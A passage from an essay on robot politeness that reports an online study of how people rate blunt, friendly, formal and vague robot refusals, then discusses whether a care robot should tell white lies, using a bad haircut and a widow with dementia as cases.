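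In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 200 people, who each watched four short videos. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Style | What the robot said | Effective | Appropriate | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 5.17 | 5.76 | 3.83 |
| Friendly | Called the person "friend" and joked about getting into trouble | 4.63 | 5.24 | 3.18 |
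| Formal | Apologized and said that "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 5.13 | 6.14 | 2.25 |
| Vague | "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 4.05 | 5.14 | 3.13 |

People found the formal refusal the most polite and appropriate, and expected it to work about as well as the blunt one. They found the vague reply, which was meant to be the most cautious, no more polite than the friendly one and the least likely to work. One participant complained that the teammate could not tell whether the answer was yes or no. These results support designing robots to be polite without hinting.

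Mott and colleagues recommend that a robot adjust its tone to the offense, as long as it stays direct. Their results clearly support being direct but give little support for adjusting the tone. The requests ranged from serious (6.52 for the payment code, on a scale of wrongness from 1 to 7) to fairly minor (3.57 for the prank), yet the ratings of each refusal style changed little from one request to another. People rated the formal refusal as more polite than the requests deserved, but also as the most appropriate. They seem not to mind if a robot is more polite than someone deserves.

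The earlier laboratory study did find that the best style depended on the request. Each participant encountered all 16 combinations of request and reply and could therefore compare more, but the sample was much smaller. The range of offenses may also have been too narrow, since nobody asked the robot to injure anyone.

All three experiments measured what people thought of a refusal, but not whether it stopped anyone from asking again or doing what they had asked for themselves. The wording of a refusal may also need to vary with the people involved. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020) point out in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance* that gender strongly affects norms of polite speech. One online participant thought a person with a history of improper requests deserved a harsher reply.

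To refuse most orders, a robot could apologize briefly and say clearly what it won't do, as in "I'm sorry, I can't look in her wallet." If the order is dangerous, the robot should also say what it will do instead, as in "I won't give her a second dose. I'm calling the nurse." About 20 of the online participants raised concerns about the robot's data, including whether it would report people to a supervisor. Telling the visitor about the call lets him know he is being reported and gives him a chance to explain himself.

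### White lies

A resident comes back from the hairdresser with a bad haircut and asks the robot whether it likes her hair. Politeness seems to call for a compliment, but respect requires the robot not to deceive her.

The best argument for the white lie is that it may not deceive anyone. People who ask this question often want encouragement, and they know the polite answer is yes. On this view, "It looks lovely" is a formula like "Fine, thanks", and a robot that answers with its honest assessment has misunderstood the question. The lie also does no harm and may cheer her up for the afternoon.

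But a compliment from a robot means less than one from a friend. If the robot praises every haircut, she can't learn from its praise whether hers looks good, and she will probably notice when it says the same to her neighbors. Its compliments will then stop comforting her, and she may go on doubting what it says. She also relies on the robot to tell her whether she has taken her pills, so she should not have to work out which of its statements are only polite. If the robot has no tastes, saying "I love it" also falsely implies that it does.

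Mott and colleagues suggest that people may expect robots to follow simple rules of politeness and not to tell white lies. Their experiment didn't test this, but it fits what Lumer and Buschmeier heard in their interviews.

Often the robot can avoid the conflict. The norm against deception is a prohibition, so it doesn't require the robot to volunteer that a woman's haircut is uneven. The robot could say, "You've had it cut much shorter. Are you pleased with it?" This is true and friendly, and it lets her give her own opinion, which is probably what she wanted. If she insists on an answer, the robot can say that it isn't a judge of haircuts. But if she asks whether the back needs fixing before her granddaughter's wedding, she wants information, and the robot should tell her.

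A lie is more tempting when the truth would hurt badly. A widow with dementia asks the robot every evening when her husband will be home. If it tells her he died, she grieves as if for the first time, and by the next evening she has forgotten. Telling her the truth every day would be cruel and would leave her no better informed. But if the robot says he will be back soon, she may wait up for him.

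The robot could ask her to talk about him, which might comfort her without deceiving her. If she asks directly whether he is dead, it has no good answer, so it should fetch someone who knows her. Her family and the staff should already have agreed on what to tell her, preferably after asking her while she could still say what she would want.
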